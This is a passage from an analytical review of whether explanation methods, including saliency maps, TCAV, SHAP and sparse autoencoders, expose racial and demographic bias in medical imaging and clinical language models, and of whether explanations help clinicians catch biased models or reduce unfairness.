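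The researchers then made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and asked five radiologists to examine them. No part of the body consistently stood out. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC stayed above 0.86. They also divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained models to distinguish White patients from others. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and models given only one square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88. Models even recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

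These results suggest that the maps did not help because a heat map shows only location, and the information about race was nearly everywhere. Even an accurate map would have shown a radiologist which part of the chest the model used, but not what it had detected there.

Differences in how staff take the images could contribute, since hospitals might use different scanners or settings for different patients, and a model could detect this without anyone noticing. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the models worked on images from other institutions and two of the collections came from places that imaged all patients in the same locations with the same procedures. They could not rule out a combination of many small differences.

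A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), confirmed that models can extract more demographic information from images than doctors can. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience judged each patient's sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The features of a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, contained more of this information than the radiologists could see.

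This casts doubt on the third premise of the case for explanations, that people who see an explanation will recognise the problem. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. They recommend comparing performance by race, sex and age instead, which requires datasets that record those characteristics.

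### Encoding race and using it

The AUC of 0.86 in the table is the most worrying figure because the model had learned only to find disease. The researchers froze all of its layers except the last, which turns the model's internal features into a diagnosis. They replaced that layer with a new one and trained it to predict race. The new layer's success shows that race can be recovered from the features, but not that the original last layer used race to make its diagnoses.

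A model's features can reveal a patient's race even when race makes no difference to the diagnosis. Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and its disease score is a + b. Suppose also that a is larger than b in every patient of one race and smaller in every patient of the other. A new layer that calculated a − b would identify race perfectly, but a patient with a = 3 and b = 1 and a patient with a = 1 and b = 3 would both get a disease score of 4.

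Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the frozen-features test can rule out that a model's last layer uses race, but cannot confirm that it does. This limitation applies widely, because *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found demographic information in the features of models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images.

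Glocker and colleagues looked for other causes of the gaps between groups. Among patients with a visible problem in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, their model wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients. When the researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, these false positive rates became 21% and 20%. A model trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, had the same gap of 25% to 19% on the original Boston test set. Much of this gap therefore seems to come from differences between the patients tested rather than from a race shortcut learned in training.

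Resampling did not explain every gap. For fluid around the lungs, the true positive rate on the Stanford images was 71% for Black patients and 77% for White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. Even where resampling does explain a gap, sick Black patients who come to the hospital are still more likely to be sent home with an X-ray wrongly read as clear.

Another way to investigate whether models use a demographic characteristic is to measure how strongly they encode it and correlate this with their fairness measures, as *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes. A correlation would suggest that the characteristic affects the diagnoses.

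Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether classifiers trained on a foundation model's features rely on patient characteristics. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, six foundation models, 24 characteristics and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or pneumonia. For each characteristic, they fitted a linear equation that predicts the model's features from it, subtracted the predicted part, and trained a new classifier on what remained. If the original classifier had relied on the subtracted part, the new one should do worse.

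| Characteristic | How well the features reveal it (AUC) | Average loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features revealed heart failure less clearly than sex or race, but removing information about heart failure did at least ten times as much damage as removing information about either of the others. This makes medical sense because heart failure has visible effects on an X-ray that overlap with several of the findings. The strength of a characteristic's statistical association with a finding accounted for about half of the variation in how much removing that characteristic mattered.

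Removing race also barely changed the performance gap between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. When heart failure and an irregular heartbeat were removed too, the gap widened to 0.079, probably because the classifier lost useful medical information. The models that relied most on race did not have the largest gaps, and one of the two with the highest reliance had the smallest.

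These results are evidence against a simple race shortcut in these models, but the test removes only the race information that a linear equation can capture. A more flexible classifier could still recover race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. The test also kept the foundation models frozen, whereas hospitals often use versions that developers have trained further. The 0.071 gap is also uncertain. Averaged over all findings, the groups' AUCs were close together (0.752 to 0.767), so part of the gap reflects chance variation in the smaller groups.

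Finding race in a model's features is therefore a reason for auditors to investigate, not evidence of unfairness. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that one foundation model separated the sexes and racial groups more clearly than a model trained on CheXpert did. That makes a shortcut possible, but auditors would still have to show that the diagnoses depend on sex or race.

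### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers rarely know which shortcuts a real model uses, so they cannot tell whether an explanation has missed one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this by planting shortcuts themselves. In their main experiment, they trained models to sort children's hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, using 12,282 training images. They altered the training images of one stage, pre-puberty, by adding an "MGH" hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and with photographs of dogs.

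To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that a model had not classed as pre-puberty, added the signal, and counted how often the model's answer switched to pre-puberty. They called a model "spurious" (faulty) if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" (clean) if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and every class.

The researchers calculated three measures for saliency maps from a standard score of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for plain gradient maps of the hand X-rays.

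| Measure | What it compares | Desired result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and clean models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | The faulty and clean models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51 | 0.48 |

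The maps marked the tag when the researchers supplied images that had one. They were much worse at marking the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. The clean model did not use the tag, but its maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map of a faulty model. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

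The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who does not suspect a tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not notice a problem from the maps, but their figures are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own rule, so the two models' maps looked different. However, two clean models trained from different random starting values might also produce different maps, and an auditor with only one model would have nothing to compare it with.

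TCAV did better in some respects. It gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for medical concepts that a radiologist had marked in the hand images, such as the finger joints and the wrist, looked similar in faulty and clean models, so an auditor who tested only these concepts would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

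The researchers also tested influence functions, which rank training images by how much each one affected a prediction. When an X-ray had a tag, a faulty model's ranking contained more tagged training images. The top-ranked images also came more often from the correct class, which is normally a sign that a model is working well, so someone who did not know about the tag could easily be misled.

The last part of the study tested whether people could use the explanations. The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

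| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median answer from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from using the model. People who saw influence functions were equally neutral about the clean model. The model identified dog breeds, so the results are better evidence about people in general than about radiologists, who might notice a strange mark on an X-ray more readily or might trust a familiar-looking one.

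These results fit Adebayo and colleagues' observation that earlier demonstrations of shortcuts often concerned signals researchers already knew about or suspected. Race in an X-ray is more like the blur than the tag because it has no visible outline. An auditor might well suspect that a model uses race but could not look for it on a heat map.

### Signals that a computer can read in an explanation

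Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people miss it. They objected that the similarity measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and have no clear baseline. They instead train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a clean model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means the explanation contains no usable evidence.

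For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), the researchers trained 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. A classifier learned to tell faulty models from clean ones using the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and was tested on the other 30. With heat maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% for flat shapes and 99% to 100% for three-dimensional ones. Accuracy stayed above 98% on three-dimensional images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class it had never accompanied. A person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual. Concept-based explanations were less informative, with accuracies between 57% and 74%.

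So the first premise of the case for explanations, that they accurately show what the model relies on, may hold even when the third fails. But the classifier learned from 140 labeled models, which a hospital would not have, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the models in the test. To copy this method, an auditor would have to suspect a particular shortcut first, then train many models with and without it. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

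### Covering part of the image

Explanation methods have had successes with medical images. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who used explanations to show that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. A masking test is a simpler way to get such evidence. The auditor covers the part of the image a doctor would need and checks whether the model can still make the diagnosis.

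Sourget and colleagues applied the test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. They trained separate models on full images, images with only the lungs and images without the lungs, then tested each model on five conditions. When tested on the kind of image they were trained on, all the models reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs, even those trained on images without the lungs. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, from a model trained on images with a box covering the lungs. Models trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images of lungs alone.

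Some of this performance could be legitimate, since an enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are missing. The researchers therefore gave masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two.

Demographic information could account for part of the difference. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray angle had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77 for the five conditions. Banerjee and colleagues found that race could still be predicted from images without lungs, and the same may be true of age and sex. A model could therefore infer a patient's demographics from the uncovered parts of the image and predict whichever disease is common in that group. The masking test cannot show whether this happened.

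SHAP maps of the same models explained some cases. For enlarged hearts, they highlighted the heart and also the pacemaker, which such patients often have but which does not cause the condition. This is a shortcut that doctors can understand and developers can address. But in images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason.

A model can also pass the masking test and still use a shortcut. In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of the cup at its centre relative to the whole disc. With the disc covered, the models did little better than guessing, as they should. SHAP also highlighted the disc, which a doctor would probably have found reassuring. But when the researchers changed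 the size of the visible area in only one class of images, the AUC rose sharply, which suggests that the models were responding to the size of the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a model that relied on it could make more mistakes in groups with unusually large or small discs.

### Clinical text

Language models that read clinical notes present a partly different problem, because race and sex may appear in the notes as ordinary words. Highlighting the words that influenced a model's output may not be enough to expose its reliance on them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), cited by Adebayo and colleagues, tested several attribution methods on text with planted shortcuts and found that how well a method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A method that finds one kind of shortcut in one set of notes may therefore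 miss another elsewhere.

Counterfactuals are much easier to make in text than in images. An auditor can change "Black" to "White" in a note, leave everything else the same and compare the model's answers. This comparison can also check the explanations of models that write out their reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor prepares two versions of 1,000 notes that differ only in the patient's race, and the recommended treatment changes in 60 of them. If the written reasoning mentions race in ten of those cases and only symptoms in the other 50, it omits a factor that affected the answer in those 50. A doctor who read only one version of such a note, with a sensible explanation, would have no reason to object.

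The swap changes only the words that state the patient's race, so it leaves in place any proxies in the note, such as a neighbourhood, a type of insurance or the phrases clinicians use about certain patients. A changed answer is also not always unfair, because race can improve a prediction, as it did for advanced breast cancer.

Another approach is to look for race inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If one feature is active mainly in notes about Black patients, the model encodes race. To find out whether the model uses race, a researcher has to switch the feature off and see whether the recommendations change. If they don't, the model may still use race, because the information could be spread over several features. The X-ray models had the same problem,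 since race could still be recovered after its linear trace was removed. Kim and colleagues, who removed it, leave open whether models that combine images with text, and can read a patient's race in the text, would rely on race more than the X-ray models did.

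## Whether clinicians shown an explanation notice a biased model

The third premise of the case for explanations is that people who see an explanation recognise the problem. Most of Adebayo and colleagues' volunteers did not, but they were judging a model that identified dog breeds. The best test with clinicians is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in JAMA in 2023.

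### A trial with deliberately biased models

The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The survey contained nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. Two cases came without AI to establish a baseline, three came with predictions from a standard model, three with predictions from a biased model, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps explaining the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

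Each clinician encountered one of three planted biases, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of the heat maps. The researchers had trained a model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, and its map highlighted bone outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such maps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

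| Help given | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes zero, so the maps may have had no effect, but it is also consistent with a small harm or a benefit of five or six points. The maps are unlikely to have made up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, because even a 7.2-point benefit would be less than two thirds of that loss.

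With the standard model, the heat maps were associated with a gain of 1.5 points, only slightly less than the 2.3 points with the biased model. If clinicians had been using the maps to detect bias, the maps should have helped much more when the model was biased.

Accuracy fell mainly because of false alarms, which makes sense for models that always predicted disease in certain patients. The trial measured clinicians' diagnoses but not whether they noticed the bias. Some may have found a map odd and followed the prediction anyway.

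Other people might do better. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and a warning helped some of Adebayo and colleagues' volunteers. Clinicians with more training in reading images might also have understood the maps better. But the planted biases were crude and the maps pointed at the wrong part of the body, whereas a real model that relies on race would probably produce a map that looks normal, as Banerjee and colleagues' models did.

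### Other studies of clinicians and explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, and the other two found no effect or a mixed one. Greater trust is a poor sign for the third premise unless clinicians trust the model less when it is wrong.

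In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions in response to the maps were wrong. In a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, the researchers designed the explanations by hand. Heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, even with numerical attributes added.

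*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides the best evidence that explanations help. In the study, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those shown explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for ill and healthy patients) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those shown predictions alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. Explanations can evidently help radiologists overrule some wrong predictions, but radiologists could do this without recognising that the wrong predictions fall mostly on one group of patients.

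Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. When 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another small study presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and reported better accuracy and better-placed trust. In the largest such study, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to heat maps, but they were not experts and the result concerned trust, understanding and satisfaction.

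Some attempts to make explanations more useful could hide a bias. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a model's insulin doses with a relative of SHAP that also credits pairs of inputs. They penalised explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge until a panel of three experts found the explanations sensible. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. But the penalties altered the explanations, not the model that set the doses, so if that model relied on something medically absurd, the procedure would tend to remove the evidence of it from the explanations.

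Few trials report results by patient group. One that does is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs of light and dark skin. They received an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation, which was a heat map, similar images, or a written rationale from a language model. Their accuracy was 4.6 points lower on dark skin than on light skin before they saw the prediction and 2.9 points lower afterwards, though neither gap was statistically significant. The researchers had aimed for a model that served both skin tones about equally, so there was little bias for an explanation to reveal, and any improvement in fairness came from the quality of the advice. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which a model that was right 84% of the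 time narrowed the skin-tone gap among physicians and one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians in Xu and colleagues' trial, whichever explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 and takes this to mean that clinicians caught the AI's errors. Another possibility is that bad advice had few correct answers to change, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. In the Michigan trial, where clinicians started at 73%, bad advice lowered accuracy substantially.

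The same project tested 623 members of the public on telling melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if a language model also explained it. The explanations seldom described features the mole didn't have, but they made the wrong answer sound reasonable.

### Why one patient is not enough

A clinician who reads every explanation correctly may still be unable to notice a fairness gap, because a gap is a difference between rates and she sees one patient at a time. The invented model from the first section finds 80% of ill patients in group A, and she wonders whether it also finds 80% in group B or only 60%. It would miss 20% of ill patients in group B in the first case and 40% in the second, so seeing one missed doubles the odds that the model has a gap. Seeing one correctly flagged multiplies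 those odds by 0.75. Neither result is strong evidence, and the explanations of both predictions may look normal.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test, she would need about 80 ill patients from each group. At the disease rates in that example, she would have to follow about 400 patients in group A and 800 in group B. She would also have to find out which unflagged patients were ill, and unflagged patients tend not to get a follow-up test.

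In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart disease. Half saw a white man play the patient and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four questions, then could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4, a language model. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The advice helped both groups about equally, so a gap of 15 points remained in the woman's favour. No physician could have noticed this gap, since each saw only one of the patients. The researchers found it by comparing the two groups of 25.

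Explanations of single cases have a similar limit. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is a study of cancer staging from scans. In it, one type of explanation let users check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not evaluate the model's logic for classifying patients. A more abstract display exposed some faults in that logic, but users found it hard to interpret.

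A summary of performance by group can reveal disparities that are not visible in an individual case. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model found 60% of cases among Black patients and 43% among White patients, but it raised false alarms for 11% of healthy Black patients and 6% of healthy White patients. A hospital could see these differences in a small table, but not in heat maps, however many it examined.

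It is less clear what a doctor should do with such a table at the bedside. In the invented example, the model misses twice as large a share of ill patients in group B, but about 5% of unflagged patients in each group are ill, because the disease is rarer in group B. The doctor would therefore have no reason to distrust a negative result more for a patient in group B, though she would have reason to distrust a positive one more, since it is right less often in that group. The gap in missed patients is mainly a problem for whoever chooses the model or sets its threshold.

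Summary performance measures can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model appeared to work much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A hospital that trusted the first comparison might have concluded that the model served its Black patients particularly well.

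The table may also compare the wrong groups. Bissoto and colleagues used a program to sort the X-rays into 15 clusters, based on image features and the model's own predictions. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as race, age and X-ray angle. Some of that spread comes from using the predictions to form the clusters, because a cluster of images that the model mostly called positive will have a high true positive rate. The clusters still helped identify possible problems to investigate. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst clusters, which a comparison by race and sex would not have shown.

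### Rules on explanation and oversight

American regulators rely partly on clinicians to check a model's reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked developers to make that reasoning transparent enough for clinicians to review, the University of Michigan reported in 2023. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyses medical images does not qualify. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for bias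 and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups, and the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay. In a review cited by Bissoto and colleagues, fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices provided information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups.

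## Using explanations to make a model fairer

The fourth premise of the case for explanations is that when an explanation accurately shows that a model relies on something unfair, and someone notices, this leads to a fix that narrows the gap. Developers could delete the input, penalise the model for relying on it, train the model to use the evidence experts use, or choose a different model that is just as accurate. But they can also narrow the gap without any explanation, by adding a penalty on it to the training objective. A smaller gap therefore supports the premise only if the explanation contributed something that this penalty would not have.

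### Deleting an input

Deleting an input works best when the model is a short formula and outside evidence shows that the input is wrong. The old formula for kidney function had a visible race multiplier, and dropping it removes its whole effect. The multiplier raised Black patients' values by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. A Black patient with an uncorrected value of 18 would get about 21, just above the maximum of 20 for joining the American transplant waiting list.

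A trained model is harder to repair because other inputs can take over part of a deleted input's role when the model is retrained. *FAIM* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested deletion on models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. It measured the equalized-odds gap, which is the range in true positive rates or in false positive rates across combinations of race and sex, whichever is larger. Deleting race and sex cut this gap from 31.6 to 15.9 percentage points at a Boston hospital, but only from 29.9 to 25.2 points at Singapore General Hospital. The models still had vital signs, triage scores and health records, which can differ between groups.

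Deleting race from a model can also harm the group the deletion was meant to protect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not help predict the disease. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. The likely reason is that many had a family history that was never recorded.

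A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In this study that weight was an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants, and the model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race changed the odds ratio to 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half predicted to be at higher risk when the model included race, and 66.1% when it didn't. An auditor who saw race among the attributions and removed it from the model would therefore have shifted screening away from Black patients. She could not have detected this from the AUC, which differed by only 0.003 among Black participants.

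A smaller gap between groups may not be an improvement. Deleting race from the breast cancer model described earlier made it miss more Black women with advanced cancer. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that the share of Asian women with advanced cancer who were rated at intermediate or high risk rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. Together, these changes shrank the gap between the two groups from 69 to 31 percentage points. But advanced cancer was nearly three times as common among the Black women, so deleting race made the model miss far more cancers than it newly caught.

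The result can also depend on the fairness measure. In the colorectal recurrence study, Khor and colleagues found that including race narrowed the difference in the rate of missed recurrences between Hispanic and White patients from 8.9 to 1.3 percentage points. But it widened the range of false positive rates across four racial groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

### Switching off a feature inside a language model

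A sparse autoencoder may find an internal feature that represents race in a language model, which has no race column that a developer could delete. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for such a feature in two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They used hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In each version, a single feature predicted whether the patient was Black, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72. The features responded to "African American" but also to words about cocaine use and incarceration.

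When the researchers turned the feature up, the share of patients the model labelled at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger. The feature therefore affects the output, though the model's written reasoning never mentioned race.

The researchers then tried switching the feature off. In an easy task, the models invented a patient with a given condition. The table shows how many of these patients were Black.

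| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, the models assessed hospital notes or decided whether to give pain relief, and the researchers changed only the patient's stated race. Switching off all the race-related features they could find had no effect in three of five tests and little in the other two. In the fibroids test, describing the patient as Black instead of White multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.67 with those features on and 1.58 with them off. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases race is spread across many features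 and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, switching off more features could also remove medical information.

### Penalising attributions during training

Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, put SHAP values directly into the training objective. The researchers worked at Experian, a credit-reporting company, and used no clinical data. At each round of training, their method fits a simple linear model that tries to predict the main model's scores from group membership alone. It then penalises the SHAP values of group membership in that simple model:

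L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × C × Σ φᵢ²

φᵢ = β(zᵢ − z̄)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i is in one group and 0 if in the other, z̄ is the average of z, and β is the slope of the simple model. The constant C puts the two terms on a similar scale, and λ sets how much fairness counts.

With only one yes-or-no input, β is the difference between the two groups' average scores, so the penalty is proportional to the square of that difference. This is an ordinary demographic parity penalty, which a developer could write without SHAP.

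The Experian method narrowed gaps, while the penalty in the census experiment by Begley and colleagues barely did, because that penalty targeted only the model's own use of sex and the model could use marital status instead. In the Experian method, group membership is the simple model's only input, so β includes the effect of every proxy. Begley and colleagues' attributions help to locate a gap, but to close it they propose learning a correction with existing fairness algorithms.

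On census data, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 narrowed the gaps and lowered accuracy by about four points. On credit data, the same increase eliminated the gaps in both favourable decisions and true positive rates, but only because every applicant's score rose above the threshold. A hospital could achieve the same equality by flagging every patient. At λ = 0.7, the credit model still distinguished between applicants, with gaps of 3.5 and 1.3 points and an AUC about 0.06 lower than without the penalty.

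The penalty can instead target inputs that an expert considers irrelevant. For an X-ray, let aⱼ be the attribution to pixel j, and let mⱼ be 1 if the pixel lies outside the area a radiologist would use and 0 if it lies inside:

L = prediction loss + λ × Σ mⱼaⱼ²

This could discourage a model from using a hospital tag or a pacemaker, which a radiologist can outline. It is less promising for race, because Banerjee and colleagues' models could recognise race from almost any part of the chest. Experts may also approve an explanation without the model changing, as could happen in the insulin study by He and colleagues. Evidence on fairness is scarce here because researchers seldom involve clinicians in reducing bias, as Liu and colleagues found in their review.

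### An ordinary penalty with SHAP alongside it

Goswami, Chatterjee and Sekh (2026), in *FairMed-XGB*, present SHAP as part of a method for reducing gender bias in emergency and intensive care. The method trains a gradient boosting model with this objective:

L = prediction loss + λ(w₁ × parity gap + w₂ × Theil index + w₃ × Wasserstein distance)

The parity gap is the demographic parity gap between men and women. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart men's and women's risk scores are, and the Theil index measures how unequal the scores are across all patients. An automated search sets λ and the three weights to balance AUC against fairness.

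| Data | Parity gap before (points) | After | Wasserstein distance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: diagnoses | 37 | 24 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Emergency: medication | 63 | 31 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Emergency: triage | 24 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Emergency: vital signs | 52 | 21 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Intensive care: care | 99 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Intensive care: diagnoses | 98 | 87 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
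| Intensive care: treatment | 99 | 89 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The AUC fell by less than 0.02. The paper's summary gives a 40–51% cut in the parity gap for the emergency data, but the figures above imply a cut of 17–60%.

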